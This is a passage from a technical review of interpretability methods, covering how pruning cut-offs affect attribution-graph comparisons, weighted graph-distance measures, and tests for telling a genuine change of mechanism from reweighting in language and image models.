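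The choice of test also affected whether layer 1 appeared to matter to the mechanism. After the researchers removed the layer 1 attention outputs from the graph for v, the probability of the closing bracket stayed close to 1 when they removed everything outside the graph, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial removal. Layer 1 did matter, although the simpler test didn't show it, because removing the same outputs from the full model reduced the probability from 0.547 to 0.015.

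### Averaging over circuit sizes

Instead of choosing one cut-off, researchers can score a method over a range of circuit sizes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) does this with two measures, which Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe and try to improve on. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges, where 1 means that it performs as well as the full model. The measures are

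CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out edges that work against the right answer. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half. The method's CPR is 1.0, the same as a perfect copy of the model, but its CMD is 0.5, while a perfect copy's is 0.

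These measures make it harder for a method to look good because of one lucky cut-off, but the selection rule still affects the result. Nikankin and colleagues used one method to score edges and varied how they built the circuit from the scores. On GPT-2's naming task, the benchmark's standard rule had a CMD of 0.041 on validation data. Reserving a set share of places for edges with positive scores reduced it to 0.022, while keeping only edges with consistent scores across resampled data raised it to 0.097. No rule was best for every model and task.

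Part of the difficulty is that some scores don't have a stable sign. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on the naming task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions had positive scores in some samples and negative ones in others. (These figures leave out edges with average scores very close to zero.)

MIB's averages measure how well a method recovers one behaviour, not how much two circuits overlap. A researcher could average the overlap between two tokens' graphs over many cut-offs in the same way. But an average of 0.5 could mean that the graphs overlap by half at every cut-off, or that they share all their strongest edges and none of their weaker ones, and plotting overlap against the cut-off would distinguish these cases.

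Some researchers look for a plateau, a range of cut-offs over which results barely change. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace which earlier turns of a conversation a statement depends on, using graphs that link turns rather than features inside a model. At each turn, they keep the links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest one, and they report a plateau within which performance is insensitive to this value. A plateau in average performance is good evidence that the choice of 85% did not produce the main result. It is weaker evidence about any single graph, where links could still appear or disappear as the cut-off changes, as long as gains and losses in accuracy roughly balance.

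### Reading meaning from the statistics of a pruned graph

Statistics that summarize a graph's shape can also depend on the cut-off. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses such statistics to detect mistakes. The researchers built a graph at the last token of each reasoning step written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and pruned it to keep a set share of influence (they give 80% as an example). They then trained a classifier to predict whether the step was correct, using statistics of the pruned graph such as the number of features, the density of edges and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

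On arithmetic problems, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%.

The paper varies the transcoders' training data, the type of classifier, the groups of statistics and the token at which the graph is built, but it doesn't report results for different cut-offs. This matters little for the classifier's accuracy, because every step went through the same pruning and the researchers measured accuracy on separate test data, but it matters more for interpreting the statistics. The paper suggests that a sparse, fragmented graph may indicate a breakdown in the flow of information. Under a cumulative cut-off, however, a graph also shrinks when a few nodes hold most of the influence, and it can fragment when weak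 links between groups of nodes fall below the cut-off. Repeating the analysis at cut-offs of 70% and 90% would show whether correct and incorrect steps still differ in the same direction.

The shape of the graph also contributed the least to the classifier. Its score on arithmetic fell from 92.5% to 90.9% without the statistics on shape and paths, and to 88.3% without those on the influence and activation of nodes. The paper's strongest evidence about mechanism came from an intervention. Given the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. When the researchers set a single multiplication feature to zero, the model added the other 7 first and reached the right answer.

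Motif counts are also sensitive to the cut-off. A motif is a small pattern of connections, such as a feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Researchers count how often each motif occurs and compare the counts with those in randomised graphs. If the weight of the direct edge from A to C falls from just above the cut-off to just below it, the loop becomes a chain. The count of feedforward loops goes down and the count of chains goes up, which can look like rewiring.

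Density has an even larger effect, since a feedforward loop survives only if all three of its edges do. If pruning removed half of the edges at random, only an eighth of the loops would remain. Comparing the pruned graph with randomised graphs that have the same number of connections per node corrects for some of this. But a feedforward loop is a triangle with directed edges, and pruning alone can produce an excess of triangles, as it did in Cantwell and colleagues' model. A motif profile can also stay much the same across cut-offs while the edges that form the motifs change, so a stable profile doesn't show that the circuit is stable.

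### A sweep for a pair of tokens

To find out whether a difference between two tokens depends on the cut-off, a researcher can repeat the comparison over a grid of settings:

1. Save both graphs with all their weights before pruning. Use the same software, the same limit on the number of features, the same way of matching nodes and the same rule for breaking ties.
2. Choose one type of rule and keep it throughout. For the cumulative rule of Ameisen and colleagues, a reasonable grid would be 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for nodes and 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 for edges. This covers the common settings and gives 20 combinations.
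3. At each combination, prune both graphs and record their sizes, their Jaccard overlap and the highest overlap that those sizes allow.
4. At each combination, also compare token t's graph with itself at a slightly different setting, and do the same for token t+1.
5. Plot the overlap between the tokens against the edge cut-off, with one line for each node cut-off, and add the overlaps from step 4 to the same plot.
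6. For each edge or path that supports a claim about mechanism, report the range of settings over which it appears for one token and not for the other.

Steps 3 to 5 describe the graphs as a whole, and step 6 tests the specific claim. With a fixed cut-off on the score, an edge appears in only one graph when the cut-off lies between its two scores, so the range of cut-offs that produce a difference has width |s_t − s_t+1|. In the six-edge example, edge 3 appears in only one graph at cut-offs from 0.09 to just under 0.11. An edge whose score fell from 0.30 to zero would do so at every cut-off below 0.30.

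For a cumulative rule with the node cut-off fixed, let c_t be the lowest cumulative share at which the edge enters token t's graph. The edge appears in only one graph when the chosen share lies between c_t and c_{t+1}. For example, an edge that entered at 0.93 for token t and 0.985 for token t+1 would appear in neither graph at 0.90, only in token t's graph at 0.95 and 0.98, and in both at 0.99. An edge that entered at 0.40 for token t and had no weight for token t+1 would appear only in token t's graph at every setting in the grid that kept its nodes.

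The width of a cumulative range can be misleading on its own, because a small step in the share between 0.98 and 0.99 can add thousands of very weak edges. The report should therefore include the edge's two scores as well as the range. It should also show where the node cut-off affects the result. An edge that disappears only when the node cut-off falls to 0.6 may be missing because one of its nodes was pruned, not because its own weight fell.

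If a difference appears in all 20 combinations, it doesn't depend on one arbitrary value. These are not 20 independent confirmations, though, because neighbouring settings use the same scores. A difference confined to one or two neighbouring settings is more likely to be a threshold crossing, and the researcher should describe it as one unless an intervention shows otherwise.

The sweep adds little time because it reuses the full graph, which is the slowest part to compute. In Parekh's experiments, pruning a graph under all the settings and computing the consensus took 0.19 seconds, adding about 5.5% to the time of the attribution run.

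## Comparing whole graphs without a cut-off

A threshold sweep shows whether a difference between two tokens' graphs depends on the cut-off, but at each setting it still counts every edge as either present or absent. Researchers can instead save both graphs before pruning and compare the weights of all their edges. A fall in an edge's weight from 0.11 to 0.09 then counts as a change of 0.02, wherever the cut-off would have been.

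The comparison still requires matched nodes. *Comparing methods for comparing networks* (Tantardini, Ieva and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two airlines whose routes both form a star, one centred on Amsterdam and the other on Berlin. The networks are alike if only their shapes are compared, but very different if each airport in one is matched to the same airport in the other.

### Adding up the differences

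To compare two graphs, list every edge that occurs in either. Let x_e be the weight of edge e at token t and y_e its weight at token t+1, with zero for a missing edge. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences:

L1(x, y) = Σ_e |x_e − y_e|

If the weights are shares that add up to 1, whatever some edges lose, others gain. Halving the L1 distance then gives the total variation, which is the share of weight that would have to move to turn one graph into the other:

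TV(x, y) = ½ Σ_e |x_e − y_e|

Total variation runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for graphs with no edge in common. In the six-edge example, four shares changed by 0.02 each, so the L1 distance is 0.08 and the total variation is half that, 0.04. But the pruned graphs had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33.

Total variation can also be interpreted in terms of probability. Suppose two people each draw one edge at random, one using the shares at token t as probabilities and the other using those at t+1. The highest possible chance that they draw the same edge is 1 minus the total variation, as *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions* (2018) explains. In the six-edge example, this is 96%.

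Shares leave out the overall scale. If every contribution halved between the two tokens, the total variation distance between the shares would be zero, but the L1 distance between the raw weights would be half the first graph's total weight. A researcher who uses shares should therefore also report each graph's total weight.

Shares also leave out signs, because the calculation takes absolute values first. If an edge's weight flips from positive to negative while its share stays at 0.11, the total variation doesn't change. One remedy is to list every edge twice, once for positive weight and once for negative weight. The flip then moves 0.11 from one entry to the other, which raises the total variation by 0.11.

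Weighted Jaccard extends the Jaccard overlap to edges with different strengths. *Improved Consistent Weighted Sampling Revisited* (2017) gives the formula for non-negative weights:

J_w(x, y) = Σ_e min(x_e, y_e) / Σ_e max(x_e, y_e)

For the six-edge example this is 0.96/1.04, or 0.92. When the weights are shares, the smaller values always add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, so

J_w = (1 − TV) / (1 + TV)

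When both are computed on shares, weighted Jaccard and total variation carry the same information, so reporting both adds no evidence. They can differ if weighted Jaccard is computed on raw weights. For example, doubling every weight lowers weighted Jaccard to 0.5 but leaves the total variation of the shares at zero.

### Cosine similarity and rank correlation

Cosine similarity treats each graph's list of weights as a vector and measures the angle between the two vectors:

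cos(x, y) = Σ_e x_e y_e / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. It is 1 when one graph's weights are a positive multiple of the other's, so it ignores overall scale. Unlike shares, it can use signed weights. The six-edge example has a cosine similarity of 0.996.

Because cosine similarity squares the weights, weak edges have little effect on it, even when there are many of them. Suppose one edge holds half of a graph's total weight and 500 weak edges hold 0.1% each. At the next token, the strong edge stays the same, but 500 different weak edges replace the old ones. Half of the weight has moved, so the total variation is 0.50 and the weighted Jaccard is 0.33, but the cosine similarity is still 0.998.

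The two kinds of measure can therefore give very different impressions of the same data. Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond named methods*, compared 30 directed, weighted networks of teaching activities with the same nine nodes. Weighted Jaccard was low for almost every pair, while cosine similarity was spread more widely. They chose cosine similarity because its wider spread made the networks easier to group. That is a good reason for grouping, but it doesn't show that cosine similarity is the better measure of how much two networks differ.

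Rank correlation compares the order of the edges instead of their weights. If d_e is the difference between an edge's ranks in the two graphs, and m is the number of edges, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_e d_e² / (m(m² − 1))

when no edges are tied. (With ties, the usual method gives tied edges their average rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks.) The six-edge example has a rank correlation of only 0.52, because a shift of 0.02 was enough to put edges 5 and 6 ahead of edges 3 and 4.

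Large graphs make this problem worse. In Parekh's experiments, the core held 78% of the total weight but made up under 2% of the edges needed to reach 96%. A rank correlation over all those edges would mostly measure the order of the weak ones.

### Two changes that pruning cannot tell apart

A contrasting case starts from the same six edges at token t, but at t+1 the shares are 0.36, 0.24, 0.01, 0.01, 0.19 and 0.19. Edges 3 and 4 have almost disappeared, and the shares of edges 5 and 6 have more than doubled. Pruning at a cut-off of 0.10 keeps edges 1, 2, 5 and 6 at t+1, as it did in the original example. The pruned graphs therefore look the same in both cases, although five times as much weight moved in the second.

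| Measure | Original example | Contrasting case | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap at a cut-off of 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | How far a score lies from the cut-off |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.20 | Scale, signs, paths |
| Weighted Jaccard, using shares | 0.92 | 0.67 | Scale, signs, paths |
| Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 0.920 | Scale, most weak edges, paths |
| Rank correlation | 0.52 | 0.52 | The sizes of the weights, paths |

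Rank correlation distinguishes the two cases no better than the cut-off does, because the edges have the same order at t+1 in both. The measure therefore has to use the size of the change as well as leave out the cut-off.

A total variation of 0.20 rules out the explanation that edges 3 to 6 moved only slightly across the cut-off, but it doesn't by itself show that the mechanism switched. If edges 3 and 4 form one route and edges 5 and 6 another, the first route's share fell from 22% to 2% and the second's rose from 18% to 38%. But both routes were active at token t, and edges 1 and 2, which together held 60% of the weight, did not change.

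Total variation also doesn't distinguish a few large changes from many small ones. A second number can help, the effective number of edges that changed:

n = (Σ_e |x_e − y_e|)² / Σ_e (x_e − y_e)²

If k edges change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, n equals k. In both six-edge cases, n is 4. In the example with 500 weak edges, n is 1,000, because 500 edges vanished and 500 appeared. If one edge with half the total weight had vanished and another of equal weight had appeared, the total variation would also have been 0.50, but n would have been 2.

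Some researchers combine several measures. *XU-RS* (2026), which traces a language model's uncertainty back to its input tokens, checks whether attributions stay the same when the calculation uses a finer numerical approximation. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, a rank correlation of at least 0.95 and an overlap of at least 0.80 between the top three tokens. It also requires a relative Euclidean distance, ‖x − y‖ / ‖y‖, of at most 0.10, because cosine similarity does not detect a change in scale.

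Under these limits, the original six-edge example would pass on cosine similarity and relative distance (0.08) but fail on both ranking measures. The contrasting case would fail on all four, with a relative distance of 0.39. The limits come from a check on repeated calculations for one output, where any difference is an error, so they are too strict for comparing graphs of two different tokens. *XU-RS* describes them as operational choices.

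### Shares by source

A simpler comparison groups the sources and adds up the weight that comes from each group. The groups might be the prompt and the generated text, or features and error nodes. The share of group G is

share(G) = Σ_{e from G} |w_e| / Σ_e |w_e|

where w_e is the weight of edge e. Group shares are easy to read and don't require a match for every feature, only a decision about which group it belongs to. But changes within a group cancel out. In the contrasting case, suppose edges 3 and 5 come from one group and edges 4 and 6 from another. Each group supplies 20% of the weight at both tokens, so the comparison shows no change. Merging edges into groups can reduce the total variation but never increase it.

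Group shares also depend on how negative weights are handled. In the small graph used earlier to explain influence, the output's inputs were 6, −3 and 1, and their absolute values gave shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses whole tokens as nodes and sets negative weights to zero, which would change these shares to 86%, 0% and 14%. The paper acknowledges that suppression can be informative, but argues that passing negative values along many steps produces unstable sizes, alternating signs and contributions that cancel.

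The comparison also depends on whether the shares count direct contributions or whole paths. Suppose a token gets 45% of its input directly from the prompt and 55% from an earlier generated token, which depended entirely on the prompt. The prompt's direct share is 45%, but its total influence, including the path through the generated token, is 100%. In the token graphs in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, the prompt's total influence is always 100%, because every path eventually leads back to the prompt. A fall in the prompt's direct share therefore doesn't mean the prompt has stopped mattering.

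### Distances that take paths into account

All the measures so far treat the edges as a list, so two edges with the same weight that change by the same amount count equally, even if one is the only link between two parts of the graph. Koutra, Vogelstein and Faloutsos (2013), in *DELTACON*, illustrate the problem with a barbell-shaped graph, in which a single bridge joins two tightly connected groups of nodes. Removing the bridge gives the same edge overlap with the original as removing an edge inside one group, but only removing the bridge cuts the graph in two.

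Their measure, DeltaCon, first calculates how strongly each pair of nodes is connected over paths of every length. If A is the matrix of edge weights, D a diagonal matrix with each node's total edge weight, and I the identity matrix, the connection strengths are

S = (I + ε²D − εA)⁻¹

The constant ε is 1/(1 + the largest entry of D). Ignoring the term with D, the inverse is I + εA + ε²A² + …, so longer paths count for less. This resembles the influence matrix of Ameisen and colleagues, which adds up the powers of A without ε after normalising each node's inputs. DeltaCon then compares the two graphs' matrices entry by entry:

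d = √( Σ_ij (√S¹_ij − √S²_ij)² )

and converts the distance into a similarity, 1/(1 + d).

Koutra and colleagues designed DeltaCon to meet four conditions. Changes that disconnect a graph should count more than changes that don't, removing a heavy edge should count more than removing a light one, a given change should count more in a sparse graph than in a dense one of the same size, and targeted changes should count more than random ones. *The Resistance Perturbation Distance* (2016) found cases where DeltaCon fails the third condition. Changing one edge produced a larger DeltaCon distance in a graph where every node is linked to every other than in much sparser stars and paths. This matters in practice because attribution graphs are very dense before pruning.

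Koutra and colleagues use square roots to make the measure more sensitive to small changes, but this may cause another difficulty. A connection that falls from 0.0001 to zero adds 0.0001 to the sum under the outer root, while one that falls from 0.5000 to 0.4999 adds about 1/20,000 as much. Most connections in an attribution graph are very weak, so the distance could mainly reflect weak connections that appear or disappear. Cosine similarity has the opposite bias, toward the strongest connections.

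For attribution graphs, comparing each node's influence on the output may be simpler. In the same small graph, feature F1 has twice as much influence on the output as feature F2, and both receive input from the prompt tokens E1 and E2. Moving one unit of F1's input from E1 to E2 lowers E1's influence on the output from 0.73 to 0.61. The same move at F2 lowers it only to 0.655. The total variation over the raw edge weights is 0.05 in both cases, because this measure doesn't account for F1's greater influence on the output.

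Computing time should not be an obstacle. The simple version of DeltaCon needs a value for every pair of nodes, but a faster approximation handled a graph of 1.6 million nodes in about 160 seconds. According to Tantardini and colleagues, a later extension also identifies the nodes and edges that contribute most to a difference, which would help a researcher decide what to test. Signs are still a problem, because DeltaCon takes square roots and needs non-negative connection strengths.

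### How attributions change over an answer

Cho and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of how attributions change from token to token. They found that the similarity between nearby tokens faded within about 13 tokens, and that the generated text eventually overtook the prompt as a direct source. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 150 prompts for the comparisons between tokens and 40 for the sources.

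They also measured the total size of the prompt's contributions to each token. It was largest for the first one or two tokens, then declined smoothly, and was still more than half its peak at position 31. This decline affects the L1 distance, one of the two measures they used to compare tokens. If the prompt's contributions all shrank by 40% between two tokens, the L1 distance would be 40% of the earlier token's total, although the total variation of the shares would be zero. They normalised attribution vectors before sorting answers into clusters, but they don't mention doing so when comparing tokens. The comparison with random answers probably corrects for part of the effect, if the random answers' attributions shrank at a similar rate.

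Together, the measurements support the claim that, on average, the prompt's direct contributions weaken and their pattern changes substantially over a few dozen tokens.

A gradual change in these averages doesn't show that each answer changed gradually. Suppose the prompt's share in every answer drops from 90% to 10% at a single token, which is equally likely to be any token from the 2nd to the 30th. The average share would fall in a straight line, by slightly less than 3 percentage points per token, even though no individual answer changed gradually. The average similarity between tokens would also decline smoothly as the gap between them grew, because tokens further apart are more likely to lie on opposite sides of a drop.

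A researcher can tell a steady decline from a sudden drop by calculating the total variation between successive tokens separately for each answer. With two groups of sources, a steady decline in one group's share from 90% to 10% would give about 0.03 at every step, while a sudden drop would give 0.80 at one step and zero at the others. The distribution of the largest step in each answer would therefore be more informative than an average curve.

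Each token also has its own target, which complicates the comparison. The features that raise the logit of "Paris" are not the ones that raise the logit of a comma, so some of the difference between successive tokens comes from the change in target. Attributions could also alternate between two patterns, one for content words and one for punctuation, while the mechanism for each stayed the same. Comparing tokens with similar roles, such as the digits of a number or the items in a list, would reduce this problem.

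The study also left out paths that run through other features, which could hide a change. If a model kept using the same final features but computed them from different words in the prompt, those features' contributions could stay almost the same. Cho and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't trace the complete effect on each token and leave that to future work.

### How attributions change while a model generates an image

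An image generator allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, because it runs the same network several times on one image, so the target can stay the same while the computation moves forward. *DifFRACT* built attribution graphs for the generator FLUX.1 schnell, which gradually turns noise into a picture over four denoising steps. It built a graph at every step for each of 20 combinations of a prompt and a target feature in the image stream.

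On average, the image stream's share of the absolute attribution rose from 10.1% at the first step to 94.6% at the last, and the text stream supplied the rest. The average fraction of edges that linked the two streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0%. All 20 targets ended with a higher image share and a smaller fraction of linking edges than they started with.

The researchers calculated these figures after pruning, so the cut-offs could have affected them. But pruning is unlikely to explain such a large change in shares. Even if it had removed half of the image stream's attribution at the first step and none of the text's, the text share before pruning would have been about 82%. If it had removed half of the text's attribution at the last step and none of the image's, the text share before pruning would have been about 10%. The fraction of linking edges is less reliable, because it counts each surviving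 edge equally whatever its weight.

Two other generators support the result to different degrees. The image share rose from 22.1% to 93.9% in FLUX.1 dev, but from 8.5% to only 63.9% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the latter relied on the text for longer.

An intervention on the original model also fits the pattern. Suppressing a group of text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. This is stronger evidence than the shares alone that the text features mattered early and not late. But four steps are too few to show whether the change was sudden or gradual. The results also don't transfer directly to language models, where each pass produces a different token.

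### When a weak edge decides the output

A large, stable core can make two graphs look almost identical even if a small difference between them determined the answer. Suppose a model has to choose between two names, and most of its graph reflects the fact that a name comes next, while edges with 1% of the weight decide which one. If those edges are replaced by others of equal total weight and nothing else changes, the total variation is 0.01, the weighted Jaccard similarity is 0.98, and the output is a different name.

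This is a serious objection to using any of these measures alone, but it does little to support pruning. A cut-off removes the edges with the least weight first, so a rule that keeps 98% of the total score could discard the decisive 1% at both tokens, whereas the unpruned comparison at least includes the change.

The decisive edges would often become visible if a researcher traced the difference between two candidates' logits, as Tan and colleagues do, instead of a single logit. If the shared part of the graph adds 9.9 to both logits and the decisive edges add 0.1 to only one, the shared part cancels and the decisive edges account for the whole difference. But the researcher has to choose a suitable alternative for each token, and the result depends on that choice.

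Path-based measures help when a weak edge is the only link to an important part of the graph. They help less if the edge carries little influence along every path, and in that case the weights alone can't show that it was decisive.

Interventions provide some support for strong attributions. Cho and colleagues scaled the activations of the ten prompt features with the largest average attributions over an answer, and compared the results with those for ten random features. Scaling the selected features changed the logits more clearly and in the expected direction, by an average of −0.093 when the researchers suppressed them and +0.232 when they amplified them. This suggests that weighting edges by attribution is reasonable on average, though it doesn't show that weak edges are harmless.

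### Weak edges, error nodes and hidden limits

The opposite objection is that unpruned graphs contain too much, since many of their weak edges may reflect quirks of the transcoder instead of anything the model does. In Parekh's analysis, 22% of the weight lay outside the core, spread over tens of thousands of weak edges. If all of those edges changed and the core did not, the total variation would be 0.22, slightly more than in the contrasting case with six edges.

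The effective number of changed edges would distinguish these cases, since it would be in the thousands for the weak edges and 4 for the six-edge graph. A researcher can also report how much of the total variation comes from the strongest edges. This requires a cut-off for which edges count as strong, but it is less harmful than pruning because an edge that crosses it moves from one subtotal to another, and its change still counts towards the total.

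Error nodes can hold a large part of the weight. In the pruned graphs of *DifFRACT* for image features, errors supplied 30% of the target's input, features 46% and the model's original inputs 12%. Pruning and other cut-offs had removed the rest. Suppose errors supply 30% at token t and 40% at t+1, while the other sources keep the same proportions among themselves. The total variation is then 0.10, although only the transcoder's fit to the model has changed.

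The remedy is to report the error share separately and recalculate the total variation for the other sources, with their shares rescaled to add up to 1. In this example the recalculated value is zero. But leaving out the errors could hide a real change if the model began to use something the transcoder doesn't represent. So when the error share is large or changes a lot, a small difference in the remaining sources' shares is weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same.

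An unpruned graph may still be incomplete. Cho and colleagues limited their attribution calculations to 4,096 features, and to 512 when they compared the prompt with the generated text. In *DifFRACT*, building one graph took up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so the researchers traced the most influential features first and stopped at that limit. They combined most of the remaining contributions into error nodes. This loses detail but keeps the totals nearly correct, so most contributions beyond the limit still count towards the shares.

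Finally, no single threshold for a large total variation applies in every case. Declaring a switch above 0.10 would again turn a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no answer, and values of 0.09 and 0.11 would receive different labels. It is more useful to compare the value with those for other pairs of tokens that are equally far apart and play similar roles. If most such pairs in ordinary answers differ by about 0.20, a value of 0.20 is unremarkable, however different the pruned graphs look.

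## Telling a real change of mechanism from reweighting

Edge weights alone can't show whether a model changed mechanism. To find out, a researcher has to work out what kind of change it was and then intervene on the model.

### Four ways two graphs can differ

In the simplest case, the model does the same computation with slightly different strengths. Suppose it is copying a name from the prompt, and the features for that name contribute a little less to one token than to the previous one. Every part still does the same job, so this is gradual reweighting.

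The model can also do the same computation with different components. For example, one attention head might copy the name for the first token and another head for the second. The edges really differ, but the rule connecting the prompt to the output is the same.

A model switches mechanism only when it computes its answer by a different rule. For example, it can answer a question by copying from a document in its prompt or by recalling a fact from training. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, made models switch between these methods in both directions by adding vectors to their activations. Making a model copy was easy, but restoring recall was more fragile, so an intervention may work well in one direction and poorly in the other.

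Finally, the graphs may differ because they have different target tokens. Successive tokens nearly always differ, so this usually accompanies the other kinds of change. A researcher can estimate its effect by tracing two candidate tokens in a single pass of the model, since any difference between those two graphs comes from the choice of target.

Whether a different route counts as a different computation depends on how researchers describe the rule. The rule "copy the word that came next last time" covers both common and rare words, but someone could describe copying rare words as a separate rule. Researchers should therefore state the rule before they test whether it changed.

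### A feature that really switches off

Pruning is not the only thing that can make an edge vanish suddenly. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function called JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's input u if it exceeds a learned value θ and otherwise returns zero:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

If θ is 1 and a feature's input falls from 1.02 to 0.98, its activation falls from 1.02 to zero. All the feature's outgoing edges then disappear, even from the unpruned graph, including one that had a weight of 0.51. An ordinary ReLU has θ = 0, so when a feature is about to switch off, its outgoing edges already have weights close to zero.

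The jump belongs to the transcoder, and the model itself may have changed very little. If the MLP's real output stays the same when the feature switches off, the error node takes over the feature's contribution, and the missing 0.51 reappears on an edge from the error node to the same target. A researcher can check this by adding the two signed weights at each token. If the sum barely changes, only the transcoder's description of the model changed. If the sum falls by about 0.51, the MLP really contributed less. (A cross-layer transcoder spreads each feature's output over several layers, so the sum has to include the error nodes of all those layers.)

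Only features at the end of the text can switch off in this way, because activations at earlier positions stay the same when the model adds a token. So if a feature at position 4 is missing from the later graph, it has not switched off.

### Attention that moves to another position

Attention can also shift sharply. A head computes a score for each earlier position, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. If a head divides its attention between two positions with scores of 6 and 4, their shares are 88% and 12%. If the scores swap, an edge from the first position through this head becomes about seven times weaker.

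The attribution graph shows the weaker edge but not why the head looked elsewhere. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. A head's score depends on the position that is looking (the query side) and the position it looks at (the key side). If the state at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of them:

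score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of a query feature and a key feature, v_i and v_j are their directions, and W_QK is a learned matrix. Further terms account for biases and reconstruction errors.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, heads attended to "Sally" partly because of features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed those features from the key side of selected heads, without changing anything else the features did. Claude 3.5 Haiku then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. On a multiple-choice question, the researchers found heads that attended to a "correct answer" feature. They could change the model's answer by weakening this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

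These pairs of features help to interpret a jump in attention. Suppose a head attends to "Sally" at one token and "Bob" at a later one. If the same pairs of features produce both high scores, the head is probably applying the same rule to a different name. If the pairs involve names at one token and correct answers at the other, the rule may have changed, although both attribution graphs might show only a strong edge from a word to the output. However, the method explains only a position's score, not the competition from other positions that determines its final share of attention.

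### A steady trend that suddenly changes the output

A model's output can change abruptly even if its internal state changes only gradually. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied models that unexpectedly switch to Chinese in the middle of an answer in another language. They found a feature for Chinese using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into features much as a transcoder does for an MLP. In five models, the feature's average input rose gradually over the tokens before the first Chinese one.

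The researchers then subtracted the feature's direction from the last layer's state just before the switch. The models switched to Chinese less often, while subtracting a feature for English made little difference. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also reports a gradual rise in five models, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

A gradual rise can have a sudden effect because the model has to choose one token. Suppose an English word has a logit of 5.0 at three successive tokens, while the logit of a Chinese word rises from 4.7 to 4.9 and then 5.1. If the model always picks the word with the higher logit, it switches to Chinese at the third token. Yet the Chinese word's logit rises by only 0.2 at each step, and its share of the two words' combined probability goes from 43% to 48% to 52%.

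Picking the top word is also a kind of cut-off. If a researcher removed the Chinese feature and recorded only the chosen word, the feature would seem to have no effect at the first two tokens and a decisive effect at the third. Measuring the difference between the logits would show that it mattered at all three. In that case, it is more accurate to say that the balance between two contributions shifted enough to change the top word than that one mechanism replaced another.

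If the feature's score also lay near the pruning cut-off, the feature might first appear in the graph just as the language changed. The two thresholds together could look like strong evidence of a switch. (The rise that Deng and colleagues found is an average over many answers, so individual cases may have been less gradual.)

### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, is the most detailed test of whether different circuits mean different computations. Bayat Makou, Niu, Dutta and Gurevych gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The correct continuation is the target word.

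The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common, or from a mixture of all four. They matched the bands for word length and kept the copying rule the same in all five conditions. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search on new data, although the difference between conditions was statistically reliable. The circuits looked specialised because, in the largest model, only 27% of a circuit's edges on average appeared in all five conditions, and circuits from different conditions had a Jaccard overlap of 0.37. But circuits from two samples of the same condition overlapped by only 0.39. Across the five models, the gap between these two overlaps was 0.01 to 0.03.

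To test whether the edges that differed between conditions also differed in function, the researchers started with the edges common to all conditions and added those that had appeared in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the models, the accuracy gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

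Edges shared by most conditions explained nearly all of the performance. The edges common to all five conditions were not enough on their own, recovering only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But in the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap.

The researchers also ran an interchange test that didn't depend on ACDC. They took the model's internal state at the end of one prompt, inserted it at the end of another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, it did in 96–99% of cases in the four larger models. This figure differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands. The best layers were mostly close to the output, where the state already contains much of the answer, so the result is stronger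 evidence about how the model represents the answer than about how the model computes it.

Many of the edges specific to one condition were borderline. The researchers ranked all edges with a separate scoring method and set the cut-off so that it kept as many edges as the ACDC circuit had. Depending on the model, 59–84% of the condition-specific edges ranked below the cut-off, compared with 20–32% of the edges common to all conditions.

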